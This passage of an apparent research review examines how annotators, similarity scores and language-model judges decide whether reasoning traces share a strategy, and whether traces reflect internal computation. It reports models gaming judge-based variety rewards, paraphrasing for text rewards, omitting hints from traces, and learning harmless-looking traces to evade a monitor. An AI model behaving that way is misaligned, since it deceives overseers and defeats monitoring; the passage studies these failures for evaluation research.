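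One possible explanation is that "decisive" sometimes means only that a verdict exists, even if it is "uncertain". If one across-family verdict were missing, there would be 76 pairs in all, 30 of them across-family, as published. The protocol also lists "uncertain" among the labels used for kappa.

However, this can't explain the kappa of 0.74. The published agreement on those 30 pairs is 90.0%, so a kappa of 0.737 implies a chance agreement of 62%. Chance agreement can't exceed the share of an annotator's most common label, and in A's table that label covers 11 of the across-family pairs, or at most 37% of 30.

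The kappa may instead come from a different pass, in which the annotators hardly ever answered "uncertain". With only two labels, the published figures would require one annotator to split the 30 pairs 21 to 9 and the other 24 to 6. The split in A's table is 11 to 10. With either of the required splits, the share of across-family pairs that A called different would change from 47.6% to 20% or 30% if "same" was A's more common answer, or to 70% or 80% if "different" was.

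The paper doesn't show which explanation is right. The counts in A's table at least add up, so the table is better evidence than the kappas, which may have been calculated from different verdicts.

### A separate test of the regions

The same annotators also judged whether the two slices in each of 72 pairs contained the same piece of reasoning. Half the pairs came from the same region and half from different regions. A's verdicts matched the regions on 64 pairs (kappa 0.78) and B's on 65 (kappa 0.81). Both kappas are well above the 0.46 for families.

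This task was probably easier than comparing the strategies of two whole runs, which requires deciding which of many steps matter. In one published example, two slices from the same region both finish an answer, while the comparison slice solves a quadratic equation. An annotator can tell these apart at a glance. Good agreement about regions also doesn't guarantee good families, because the software still has to weight the regions, link the runs and choose where to divide them.

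The reported figures for annotator agreement also don't quite match. Chen and colleagues report two disagreements on 71 decisive pairs, 97.2% agreement and a kappa of 0.97. With balanced labels, two disagreements in 71 pairs give a kappa of about 0.94, while one gives 0.97. Perhaps the annotators disagreed on two of all 72 pairs, and one of those disagreements involved an "uncertain" answer. Agreement would then be 70/72 = 97.2%, with one disagreement among the 71 decisive pairs. The annotators agreed almost perfectly in either case.

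### Finer routes or unstable boundaries?

Chen and colleagues explain the 47.6% by saying that the families divide runs more finely than the strategies people name. They therefore claim only that runs in the same family share a strategy, not that runs in different families use different ones.

In one of the across-family pairs published in the SliceGraph study, the two runs do differ visibly. Both reach the same answer to a contest problem, but one starts with numerical work and the other with theory. A reader might or might not call these different strategies.

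Alternatively, some of the boundaries may be unstable, meaning the software would put them elsewhere given slightly different runs or settings. High agreement within families doesn't rule this out. For example, suppose that of 40 correct runs of the tower problem, 30 use casework and 10 use the matching. A grouping method puts the matching runs in one family but splits the casework runs at random into three families of ten.

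- Of the 780 possible pairs, 600 are across-family, or 76.9%.
- All the within-family pairs share a strategy.
- Exactly half of the across-family pairs use different strategies.

These figures are close to the published 76.6%, 94.4% and 47.6%, although the divisions among the casework runs are meaningless. The figures would be the same if the three casework families differed in some real detail, such as how they checked the answer, so the audit's main results fit both explanations equally well.

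The instructions reserved "uncertain" verdicts for the kind of difference that Chen and colleagues have in mind, so if their explanation is right, across-family pairs that share a framework should often be "uncertain". Excluding the pairs that A called different, 10 of the remaining 21 across-family pairs were "uncertain" (48%), compared with 10 of the remaining 44 within-family pairs (23%). This supports their explanation, but only weakly with so few pairs.

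It also leaves the 11 across-family pairs that A called "same" without marking a material difference in execution, though A had that option. Such a difference may still exist in text that the 15,000-character limit removed, or in activations that don't affect the text, but in that case the annotators' verdicts can't be evidence for it.

The best evidence of instability comes from the team's own held-out test. They built the network from 32 of a cell's 64 runs, placed the slices of the other 32 in the regions of their nearest matches, and sorted those held-out runs into families. The held-out runs still formed more than one family in 91.0% of cells, but these families had little in common with the ones the same runs had belonged to in the full data (median normalised mutual information 0.24).

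Normalised mutual information measures how much one grouping reveals about another, from 0 for nothing to 1 for identical groupings. A score of 0.24 shows even less agreement than it seems to, because random groupings score above zero on average. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman explain in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* (2023) that this happens because chance matches can only raise the score. The measure also favours groupings with too many groups. Two random groupings of 24 runs into four groups of six would score 0.18 on average, and two random groupings of 32 runs into four groups of eight would score 0.12. Real families vary in size and number, so these are only rough baselines, but they suggest that much of the 0.24 could be due to chance.

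Chen and colleagues accept that the exact families are not stable in this test, and use it only to show that several families exist. The test is demanding because a network built from half the runs lacks some of the regions that distinguish the families, so the held-out families could differ from the originals even if the originals were sound. An easier test keeps the full network and splits only the runs. In that test, both halves had more than one family in 97.2% of the cells tested, and the number of families differed by 1.12 on average. This shows that the number of families is fairly stable, but not that the families are the same, because two halves can each have four families with different boundaries.

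SliceGraph also checked whether runs in different families move differently between kinds of region, for instance from one that most runs share to one where runs settle on an answer. In 80.9% of 403 cells, the differences between families were larger than nearly all of those produced by shuffling the family labels. This makes it unlikely that the families are random groups. But the families are built from the regions that runs visit, so some difference in how runs move through those regions is expected.

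Families could also be stable but reflect something other than the method, such as wording. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined features, patterns that a separate program extracts from a model's activations. Individual tokens or short stretches of context explained the vast majority of the features that had seemed to track reasoning. SliceGraph uses raw neurons, so the result may not carry over, but two runs that write the same casework in different notation could plausibly activate different neurons.

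Chen and colleagues also compared slices by their text, using a small program that measures similarity of meaning, but got a usable network in only 21 of 954 cells. They attribute this to all the slices for one problem sharing a topic. The result shows that this program can't replace the neuron lists, but it doesn't rule out that wording affects those lists.

Length is another candidate, because a longer run has more chances to visit regions. The paper reports a between-family length-variance ratio of 0.46. If, as the name suggests, this is the share of the variation in length that lies between families, it is far more than random groups would produce. The annotators' pairs were similar in length, so the audit can't show how often families separate a short solution from a long one that uses the same strategy.

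Repeating the clustering many times, with different subsets of runs and slightly different settings, could help decide between finer routes and unstable boundaries without new verdicts. The team would record how often each of the 31 across-family pairs lands in different families. If unstable boundaries explain the 11 pairs judged "same", those pairs should often land in the same family, while the 10 judged "different" should usually stay apart. If both kinds stay apart equally often, the families reflect something consistent that A did not count as strategy, and the annotators' one-sentence reasons would be a good place to look for it.

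## Replacing the annotators: similarity scores and language-model judges

Annotators can't keep up with the number of pairs that training studies produce. To measure how many approaches one trained model uses, Lee and colleagues group up to 64 solutions to each of 150 problems, which could require comparing up to 302,400 pairs. Their 17 annotators gave 160 verdicts in all. Work on this scale needs software, either a formula that scores how similar two texts are or a language-model judge.

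### Word overlap and embedding distance

Bigram distance compares the pairs of neighbouring words in two texts. It is 1 minus the number of word pairs the texts share, divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. Here are three one-line solutions to the tower problem:

- Matching: "Put the unused cube on top, then count the orderings of nine cubes."
- The same matching, reworded: "Append the leftover block and permute all nine."
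- Casework: "Fix the colour of the unused cube, then count the orderings of eight cubes."

The matching and the casework share 6 of 19 word pairs, so their distance is 0.68. The two versions of the matching share none, so their distance is 1. By this measure, the two solutions with the same strategy are further apart.

Embedding distance is 1 minus an encoder-based similarity, such as the holistic score. It depends less on exact words but strongly on topic, which all solutions to one problem share.

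Lee and colleagues compared both distances with their human labels and found errors in both directions. They attribute the errors to two causes, one of which is text that most correct solutions share whatever their approach, such as restated conditions and the answer format. By their measure, this overlap was 61.2% on the median problem. Both distances were much worse at separating same-strategy pairs from different-strategy pairs in the half of the problems with more shared text. Each half has only ten problems, so other differences between the halves could explain some of this.

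The other cause is paraphrase. The team reworded solutions without changing the approach, for instance by writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0. Even this light rewording pushed same-approach pairs further apart than different-approach pairs. However, the different-approach pairs kept their original wording, and rewording them would presumably have pushed them further apart too. The test therefore shows that a fixed cut-off can't separate strategy from wording, but the distances may still be useful when all the solutions are written in a similar style.

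A larger test used sets of four solutions. For each problem, the team drew two sets, one covering more approaches than the other, and checked how often a score ranked the broader set higher. Guessing would be right half the time. The scores did well when the narrower set had a single approach, but did much worse when it had two or three. The pattern held for four other encoders, for sets of six and for harder problems.

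Part of this drop comes from the design. Four solutions form six pairs, and adding an approach changes fewer of those pairs when the solutions already use several approaches.

| Approaches in the two sets | Different-approach pairs, narrower set | Different-approach pairs, broader set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 2 and 3 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 3 and 4 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Suppose a noisy score gives a different-approach pair a larger distance than a same-approach pair 76% of the time. If its errors are independent and normally distributed, its average over six pairs would rank the sets correctly about 88% of the time in the first row and 61% in the other two. So a mediocre score would show the drop even without a particular weakness at detecting fine differences. Either way, nobody could use such a score to tell whether a model has gone from three approaches to two. The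 test also takes its approach labels from the team's language-model judge, so its results are only as reliable as those labels.

### Matching solutions step by step

Reasoning Path Divergence (RPD), which Ju and colleagues proposed, tries to get closer to the reasoning. A language model first reduces each solution to a list of steps, and an encoder turns each step into numbers. For each step of solution A, the software finds the closest step of solution B. The divergence is the average of these distances:

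d(A, B) = (1/m) × the sum, over A's m steps, of the distance to the nearest step of B.

In this form, the order of the two solutions matters. Suppose the matching has two steps, putting the unused cube on top and counting the orderings, and the hybrid has both plus a split by colour. Every step of the matching has a close counterpart in the hybrid, so d(matching, hybrid) is near zero. The split has no counterpart in the matching, so d(hybrid, matching) is larger.

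When Lee and colleagues tested RPD on pairs, it did no better than bigram distance, despite the added summarising. The structural similarity that Sun and colleagues use also matches steps, but it agreed moderately well with their annotators' ratings. The difference between the two rubrics probably explains much of this. Sun and colleagues' annotators counted missing and reordered steps as differences, which is close to what step matching measures. Lee and colleagues' annotators judged the approach, which two solutions can share even if many of their steps differ.

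Scores for whole responses change little even when the steps change a lot. Sun and colleagues compared an English trace about whether Aristotle could have used a laptop with altered Chinese versions. A direct translation had a holistic similarity of 0.85. Reversing the order of the steps lowered this only to 0.83, and replacing the comparison of dates with vague historical claims lowered it to 0.78. The structural score fell from 0.83 to 0.37 for the vague version. It did not fall for the reversed version because it does not depend on order, so the team scores order separately.

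On the English-Spanish pairs, they also tested how well each score picks out the pairs that most annotators called "substantially different". Given one such pair and one other pair, the structural score ranked them correctly 81% of the time and the holistic score 54%, barely better than guessing. Only 11 pairs got that label, so the structural score's true figure could be anywhere from 68% to 92%.

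Step scores also depend on the encoder. Switching encoders changed the average gap between the holistic and structural scores from 0.21 to 0.13 on the same traces. A cut-off for "same" that works with one encoder may therefore fail with another, and the team compares only rankings.

### Lee and colleagues' judge

Unlike a distance, a language-model judge can apply a written definition. Lee and colleagues use GPT-5.2 as the judge. Their prompt tells it to merge when unsure, and also to review every pair of its groups and merge any two that use the same tool, structure and viewpoint. For each group, the judge returns a name, a short description of the core idea and the numbers that identify its solutions.

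The judge groups solutions in chunks of eight, then groups one representative from each of the resulting groups, so 64 solutions take nine calls instead of 2,016 pairwise comparisons. Clustering the solutions to all 150 problems costs about $7 per model tested.

The team developed the judge's prompt on separate problems and kept the annotators' 80 pairs for a final test. The judge matched the reference labels on 68 of them, or 85%. The team called this comparable to the 80% agreement between annotators.

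The 80% is the agreement between the two annotators, while the 85% is the agreement between the judge and the team's settled labels. The annotators agreed on 64 pairs, so both match the settled label there. On the other 16 pairs, exactly one annotator matches it. An annotator therefore matches the settled labels on 64 + 8 = 72 pairs on average, or 90%, which is higher than the judge's 85%.

But the 90% is inflated, because each annotator's verdict helped determine the labels. It is fairer to compare the 80% with how often the judge matches a single annotator. The judge matched the shared verdict on 62 of the 64 undisputed pairs. On each of the 16 disputed pairs, it must match one annotator and contradict the other, so it matches each annotator on 8 of them on average. That gives 62 + 8 = 70 pairs, or 87.5%. The same calculation works for Claude Sonnet 5, which the team used as a second judge.

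| Comparison | Pairs matched (of 80) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator and another | 64 | 80% |
| One annotator and the settled labels | 72 | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 and the settled labels | 68 | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 and one annotator | 70 | 87.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and the settled labels | 68 | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and one annotator | 65 | 81% |

On these pairs, then, either judge predicts an annotator's verdict about as well as another annotator does, and GPT-5.2 perhaps better.

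GPT-5.2 did worst on the disputed pairs, matching the settled label on only 6 of the 16, where tossing a coin would match 8 on average. It disagreed this often even though the people who settled these labels also wrote its prompt. With so few pairs, the shortfall could easily be chance. Still, the validation supports the judge on clear pairs but provides almost no evidence that it works on borderline ones. If half the pairs in another study were like the disputed ones, the same judge would match about 67% of settled labels.

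The two judges also made different mistakes, despite their identical totals. Claude Sonnet 5 matched 57 of the undisputed pairs and 11 of the disputed ones, so the two judges must have disagreed with each other on at least 10 of the 80 pairs.

### Sun and colleagues' judge

Sun and colleagues got a much worse result from a newer model, GPT-5.6. They gave it the same rubric as their annotators, with the labels "same", "partially different" and "substantially different", and showed it both traces without any similarity scores. It never used "substantially different". It exactly matched the annotators' majority label on 42% of items, although it was within one step of it on 96%.

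The paper says this test covered 60 English-Chinese pairs, but the published figures fit 45. The reported 42.2% and 95.6% correspond to 19 and 43 of 45 pairs, and the p-values also match a sample of 45.

The judge's ratings correlated at 0.24 with the annotators', compared with 0.42 for structural similarity. The sample is small and the intervals for the two correlations overlap, so the structural score is not clearly better. Adding the judge as a fifth coder cut Krippendorff's alpha from 0.46 to 0.24. A rough calculation from the two alphas puts the judge's chance-corrected agreement with the annotators between −0.1 and 0.1, depending on how many people rated each pair. This is partly because the judge is lenient, and alpha falls when one coder is consistently more lenient than the rest, even if that coder ranks the pairs correctly.

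One of the judge's errors involved more than a single step. Two traces answered a multiple-choice question correctly, but one eliminated the options one by one and the other identified the answer directly. The annotators labelled the pair "substantially different", while the judge labelled it "same".

The 42% isn't directly comparable to Lee and colleagues' 85%, because agreement is harder to reach with three labels than with two, and Sun and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another only 63% of the time. Sun and colleagues report the judge's pairwise agreement as 58%, which is much closer to that 63%. A majority is usually easier to match than its individual members, so they probably treated ties or partial matches differently when calculating the 42% and the 58%. By pairwise agreement, the judge did slightly worse than a person, whereas GPT-5.2 did slightly better than one in Lee and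 colleagues' study.

Several differences between the studies could account for the remaining gap:

- Lee and colleagues selected problems whose solutions they could sort into clear groups. Sun and colleagues sampled evenly across the range of both similarity scores, which probably left more borderline pairs.
- Contest mathematics has named methods that a judge can recognise. Many of Sun and colleagues' pairs come from commonsense or general academic questions, where a "strategy" is harder to name, and one trace in each pair was in Chinese.
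- Sun and colleagues' annotators labelled practice items and met to settle edge cases. The judge had only the written rubric. Lee and colleagues had revised their judge's prompt after seeing its mistakes.

The last difference may matter most, because the uncorrected judges erred in opposite directions. Early versions of Lee and colleagues' judge separated solutions too often, while Sun and colleagues' judge labeled traces as different too rarely, even though its rubric required the more different label in borderline cases. Researchers therefore can't assume that judges are biased in one direction and correct for it in advance. Running each judge on the other study's pairs would help separate the explanations.

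### Two machine coders that agree

Yang and colleagues use two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-flash, as judges. Each received a model's solution, the strategy families for that problem and four worked examples, then chose one of the families or answered "novel" or "uncertain". The two judges gave the same strategy label to 85.4% of 924 solutions (Cohen's kappa 0.805). Human coders settled the 184 solutions on which the judges disagreed about the strategy or another label.

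This design saves work only if the labels on which the machines agree are usually right. Human coders reviewed a sample of 261 of these labels and disagreed with 15%, or about 40. At that rate, they would change about 110 of the roughly 740 labels on which the machines agreed, and nobody reviewed most of those 110.

Given how often the two models agreed, independent errors would leave a shared wrong label on less than 1% of the solutions they agreed on. The observed 15% means that the models share mistakes, or that they share a standard the human coders don't. Both are likely when two models read the same prompt. For example, the notes on equivalent methods steer both models towards calling inclusion-exclusion a form of casework. Some of the 15% may also come from inconsistency among the human coders.

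In one printed example, about overlapping triangles in a hexagon, both machine judges assigned a solution by decomposition to the family of geometric transformations, and the final coding kept that doubtful label. A second judge helps find hard cases, but a human check has to include a random sample of the cases where the judges agree.

GPT-5.4 was also both a coder and one of the four models under test, which could bias its coding. The coders did not have to rank the models, which limits this risk, but a model might still be more likely to accept its own approach to a problem as valid or to recognise it as a separate strategy.

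### When the verdict becomes a reward

Some training methods reward a model for variety. If a judge decides what counts as variety, the model can earn the reward either by finding a new strategy or by writing an old one in a way that the judge labels as new.

One reward that Lee and colleagues tested gives each correct solution 1/√n, where n is the size of its group. If the judge groups eight correct solutions to the tower problem together as casework, each gets 1/√8 ≈ 0.35. If the judge splits them into two groups of four, each gets 0.50. The gain is the same whether the solutions in the second group use the matching or are casework described in unusual terms.

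To measure variety, the team estimates how many approaches would appear in 16 correct solutions drawn at random from a model's sampled ones. A group of n solutions out of M is missing from such a draw with probability

C(M − n, 16) / C(M, 16),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose a model writes 64 correct solutions to the tower problem: 56 by casework, 6 by the matching and 2 by inclusion-exclusion. Casework is certain to appear in the draw, the matching appears with probability 0.84 and inclusion-exclusion with probability 0.44. The expected number of approaches is 2.28.

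The team first tested rewards that use no judge, on a 3-billion-parameter model. By GPT-5.2's count, the untrained model had 2.30 approaches per 16 correct solutions, and plain reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers, lowered this to 1.79. Adding a reward for differences in text gave 1.52, and adding one for unusual equations gave 1.88. Over three repetitions of the training, every method stayed well below the untrained model, and the rewards for variety were indistinguishable from plain training.

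The text reward increased textual variety late in training. But 80.6% of the increase came from pairs of solutions with the same approach, so the model had learned to paraphrase.

The team then replaced these rewards with verdicts from the judge Qwen3.5-35B, because running GPT-5.2 throughout training would have cost too much. GPT-5.2 served as a held-out judge, and its verdicts did not affect the reward.

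| Training | Approaches, held-out judge | Approaches, judge used in training | Problems solved in one attempt | Problems solved within 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 2.03 | 15.2% | 60.3% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 1.79 | 1.70 | 27.8% | 64.4% |
| Judge reward, 1/√n | 1.43 | 1.66 | 29.7% | 65.0% |
| Judge reward, smoothed 1/√n | 1.50 | 1.79 | 29.4% | 64.3% |
| Judge reward, 1/n | 1.49 | 1.71 | 29.5% | 66.2% |

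With the 1/√n reward, variety was 18% lower than in the untrained model according to the judge used in training, and 38% lower according to the held-out judge. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned the training judge's preferences instead of broadening its approaches.

The best evidence for this is in the table. GPT-5.2 counted more approaches than the Qwen judge for the two models that had never trained against the Qwen judge, but fewer for all three that had. If one judge were simply stricter than the other, the difference would go in the same direction for both groups.

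The reward did little to increase even the apparent variety measured by its own judge. By the Qwen judge's count, the three variants ended between 3% below and 5% above plain reinforcement learning. The model seems to have roughly maintained its apparent variety by that count, while variety fell by the other judge's count. The experiment covers one small model, and a stronger judge might be harder to mislead.

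### How other studies checked their gains

Hu et al. and Li et al. also use language models to help reward variety, and both report success. Their main measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct.

Li and colleagues wanted a judge that used little enough compute to run on every pair, so they trained a small classifier on labels from a 70-billion-parameter model, which had marked pairs of mathematical solutions as equivalent or not. Their method raised single-attempt accuracy over plain reinforcement learning by 3.5 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.9 for a 14-billion-parameter one. Pass@128 rose by 7.6 and 10.2 points, respectively. When they instead rewarded unusual four-word sequences, the 4-billion-parameter model earned the reward by switching languages or commenting on the problem's difficulty, and its single-attempt accuracy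 fell slightly below that of plain reinforcement learning.

Hu and colleagues give more weight in training to strategies that a language-model judge rates as rare. The judge is a larger model from the same family as the one being trained, such as a 72-billion-parameter judge for a 7-billion-parameter model. They measure performance by averaging pass@k over all k up to 64. On AIME problems, this average was 0.116 after plain reinforcement learning and 0.160 with their method. The gains on physics and medical questions were under 0.01.

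These are real improvements in solving problems, but pass@k is weak evidence about strategies. A model that knows one method and carries it out correctly 1% of the time has a pass@128 of 72%. If it learns to do so 2% of the time, its pass@128 rises to 92% without any new method. Lee and colleagues' table contains an actual case. The 1/n reward raised the share of problems solved within 32 attempts from 64.4% to 66.2%, while the held-out judge's count of approaches fell from 1.79 to 1.49. (The two columns come from different problem sets, so this is not a contradiction.)

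Li and colleagues measure variety on mathematics with pass@k. On open-ended prompts they measure it more directly, with a benchmark that counts distinct responses. The count for their 8-billion-parameter model was 5.49, compared with 2.08 after plain reinforcement learning and 5.28 before any reinforcement learning. However, the classifier in their reward was trained on the same human labels as the benchmark's classifier, so the benchmark is not fully held out.

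Hu and colleagues checked by hand which strategies a model used. For 20 AIME problems, they collected human solutions, grouped those with the same main idea into one method, and counted how many of the methods appeared among the model's correct solutions in 32 attempts. Their trained model covered more methods than the untrained one on 4 problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, the count rose from two of five methods to all five.

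This is the most relevant check in either study, but it has two weaknesses. The trained model came out ahead on all four problems where the two models differed, which would happen by chance about one time in 16 if neither were better. More importantly, the check compares the trained model with the untrained one, not with a model trained by plain reinforcement learning. Only correct solutions count, and either kind of training usually produces more of them, so plain reinforcement learning might also have covered more methods on hard problems. A better test would compare the two trained models on equal numbers of correct solutions, using annotators or a judge that had no part in the reward.

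### Order and repeated runs

A judge can also change its verdict when the two solutions swap places, as the judges in *PRIMEAPE* often did when choosing the better response. Sun and colleagues checked only their human annotators for such an effect.

Swapping the order of the two traces gives a lower bound on a judge's error rate. The correct answer to "same or different?" doesn't depend on the order, so when the two verdicts differ, one of them is wrong. If the verdict changes for 10% of pairs, at least 5% of all verdicts are wrong. The true error rate may be much higher, because a judge can make the same mistake in both orders.

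Judges that cluster many solutions need a different test, in which the researcher shuffles the solutions, runs the judge several times and checks how much the groups and their number change. In Lee and colleagues' procedure, the order of the solutions can affect which ones share a chunk, which one represents each group and how the judge draws its first boundaries. Hu and colleagues' judge sets its own criteria each time, so the criteria could differ between runs.

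Because of that variation, the small differences between training methods aren't worth interpreting. When Lee and colleagues counted the approaches again with Claude Sonnet 5, the large drop from training remained, with every trained model still having fewer approaches than the untrained one, but the ranking of the trained models changed. The model trained with the reward for unusual equations had the highest count of the four under GPT-5.2 (1.88) and the lowest under Claude (1.71).

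Repeated runs of one judge are less informative than verdicts from several people. A majority vote over five runs removes occasional slips, but not errors the model makes every time, such as misplacing the boundary between strategies. At temperature zero, the five runs may be nearly identical, and counting them as five annotators would raise alpha without adding evidence. Lee and colleagues ran their judge of solution plans five times against human labels for 50 problems, but they report only averages, such as a precision of 0.96, so the spread between runs is unknown. Publishing the verdicts from each run would let readers distinguish a judge's inconsistency from its disagreement with people.

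## What a verdict of "same strategy" says about internal reasoning

Even if every annotator and judge agrees that two traces solve the tower problem by casework, they have compared only the texts, and the model may have reached 1,260 by different computations. Researchers often infer the computation from the text without checking that inference. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers about chain-of-thought by their claims. In 217 of them, the method or a safety argument relied on traces being a true account of the model's computation. Sun and colleagues are more careful and limit their claims to the visible text.

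"Same computation" needs a definition as much as "same strategy" does. At the level of single activations, two differently worded runs never match exactly. Barez and colleagues use a coarser standard to decide whether one trace is faithful. The trace has to identify the causally important parts of the computation and how they led to the answer, but it can leave out the rest. They split this into four requirements, which would apply to a casework trace for the towers as follows:

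- *Causal relevance*: the written steps make a difference, so changing the 560 towers in the green case would change the total.
- *Causal dependence*: the answer comes from these steps and not from something else, such as a remembered answer.
- *Completeness*: the trace leaves out no important cause.
- *Soundness*: the steps are valid reasoning. Barez and colleagues don't strictly require this, because a model can really reason badly.

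Two runs share a computation if the same intermediate results lead to the answer in the same way. Any pair of runs then falls into one of four categories, depending on whether their traces follow the same strategy and whether the runs share a computation.

| | Same computation | Different computation |
|---|---|---|
| **Same written strategy** | Two runs on a task that the model can't do without its written steps | One run that calculates a value, and one that works backwards to it from a hint |
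| **Different written strategy** | Two arguments for an answer that a hint had already settled | Two runs whose answers depend on the different steps they wrote |

Most of the evidence for these cells comes from studies of single traces. The SliceGraph audit did compare pairs, and annotator A judged that 11 pairs from different activation families followed the same strategy. However, those families are too unstable to represent computations.

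A verdict of "same" or "different" is most likely to hold for the internal reasoning as well when both traces are faithful. If 80% of a model's traces were faithful and the failures were independent, both traces in a pair would be faithful only 64% of the time.

### When the texts match

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a well-known example of a mismatch between a model's internal reasoning and its explanation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one internal pathway estimated that the sum was near 92, while another used the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit was 5. Together they gave 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

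Two such descriptions would count as the same strategy under every definition considered so far, including the finest, so annotators would label them "same" however the answers were computed. If both came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the computations would probably match too, although neither would be the one described. If one came from Haiku and the other from a child who really had carried the 1, the computations would differ.

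Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance. People's explanations can be wrong in a similar way. In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody gave its position as a reason. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in "Verbal Reports as Data" (1980) that reports are more trustworthy when people say what they are attending to while they work than when they explain themselves afterwards. Elizabeth Kirk and Mark Ashcraft found in "Telling Stories" (2001) that instructions favouring one strategy changed which strategies adults reported, even for simple arithmetic.

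Ericsson and Simon's distinction also limits what the addition example can show about traces. Claude gave its explanation after its answer, so the explanation can't have contributed to the answer, whereas a trace comes before the answer and might contribute to it.

Another of Anthropic's examples, which does involve a trace, required the cosine of a large number, which the model can't easily calculate. The prompt suggested that the final answer was 4. The trace gave the cosine as 0.8 and multiplied it by 5, but internally the model had divided the suggested 4 by 5 to get the cosine it needed. Someone who calculated the cosine with a calculator would write the same two steps in the same order, so annotators would have no reason to call the strategies different.

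Researchers can't routinely check pairs of traces this way. Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools, and that analysing a prompt of a few dozen words takes hours of human work. Reasoning traces are often thousands of tokens long.

Matching texts can also hide computation when they contain no reasoning. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) asked 13 models to answer arithmetic questions immediately, without working. In one condition, the numbers from 1 to 100 came between the question and the answer. This filler was the same for every question, but it raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 46% to 57% on multi-step arithmetic and from 72% to 82% on four-digit multiplication. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also improved on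 both tasks, but several other models improved on only one or neither.

An annotator who compared the filler from two of these runs would find identical text and learn nothing about how the model got either answer. It isn't clear what the models do with the filler. Baherwani and colleagues warn that part of the gain may come from changes in position or attention rather than extra work on the question.

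The text sometimes contains a clue that the model's computation differed from the written steps. Barez and colleagues describe traces with silent corrections, in which a model miscalculates the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct value of 13 without comment. Similarly, a casework trace for the towers might give the green case as 570 and still reach a total of 1,260, although 280 + 420 + 570 is 1,270. Under the rubric for the tower problem, annotators ignore arithmetic slips, which is right for comparing strategies. But a slip that doesn't carry through to the answer is evidence that the model didn't get the answer from the written sum. Annotators could mark such slips with very little extra work.

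### When the texts differ

If something that neither trace mentions determined the answer, differences between the texts are weak evidence that the computations differed. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) is the classic demonstration of such a hidden influence. The team biased the prompts, for example by always putting the correct option of multiple-choice questions in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues' summary, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the favoured option, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the explanations never mentioned the arrangement.

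*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues (not the SliceGraph team), tested newer models by putting an answer in the prompt as a hint. The models usually adopted that answer, though they would often have answered differently without it. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. They also cite a study by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, so the rate depends on the test.

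A trace that doesn't mention a hint is incomplete, but its written steps may still have affected the answer. Barez and colleagues acknowledge a criticism that tests that look for unmentioned hints can overstate unfaithfulness.

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured whether the steps still affected the answer when there was a hint. They restarted the model 50 times from each step of a trace to estimate the probability that it would reach the trace's original answer. They called a step consequential if it changed this probability by more than 0.1 and the change lasted.

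A small Qwen model judged 100 accounts of everyday conflicts in which most readers had thought the author was in the wrong. Adding a cue that the author was not in the wrong raised the model's agreement with that view from 37% to 95%. The share of traces with at least one consequential step, meaning one that noticeably changed which answer the model was heading toward, fell from 58% to 15%. Most traces produced with the cue therefore had no such step, even if their arguments looked different.

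This matters when researchers treat different strategies as independent support for an answer. Suppose the prompt for the tower problem mentions 1,260, and one run writes out the casework while another writes out the matching. Annotators would correctly call the strategies different. But if that hint determined the answer in both runs, the second run adds no support for the answer beyond the first.

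Training can also change the text of a trace without changing the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment from *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) in which the reward depended partly on what a monitor found in the trace. The models learned to write harmless-looking traces while continuing the behaviour the monitor was meant to catch.

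Rewards for variety could have the same effect, because they also depend on what a judge reads in the text. Lee and colleagues' held-out judge could detect a model that had learned one judge's preferences, but not one that wrote out a truly different method and still got its answers in the old way, because every judge reads the same text.

The computations may also overlap. Barez and colleagues argue that models often follow several routes to an answer in parallel, and that a trace can describe only one of them. A run whose trace uses casework and a run whose trace uses the matching might both also draw on a half-remembered answer. The evidence for parallel routes comes mainly from smaller models, but it suggests that the two columns of the table are the ends of a scale.

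Traces in different languages can also differ more than the computation behind them. Anthropic found that asking Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese activates some of the same internal features. The differing pairs in Sun and colleagues' study therefore don't show that the model reasoned differently in each language.

### When the model needs its written steps

The main reply to all this is that many of the examples involve questions a model can answer without writing anything down. When a model can't do that, its answer has to depend partly on the written steps.

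*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) tested whether models changed their answers when their traces were cut short, paraphrased or given inserted mistakes. On many tasks, larger models depended less on their traces. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) describes a reply by Bentham and colleagues, who found that this measure rose and fell with accuracy, and that small models looked much less unfaithful after a correction for their habit of favouring certain answer options.

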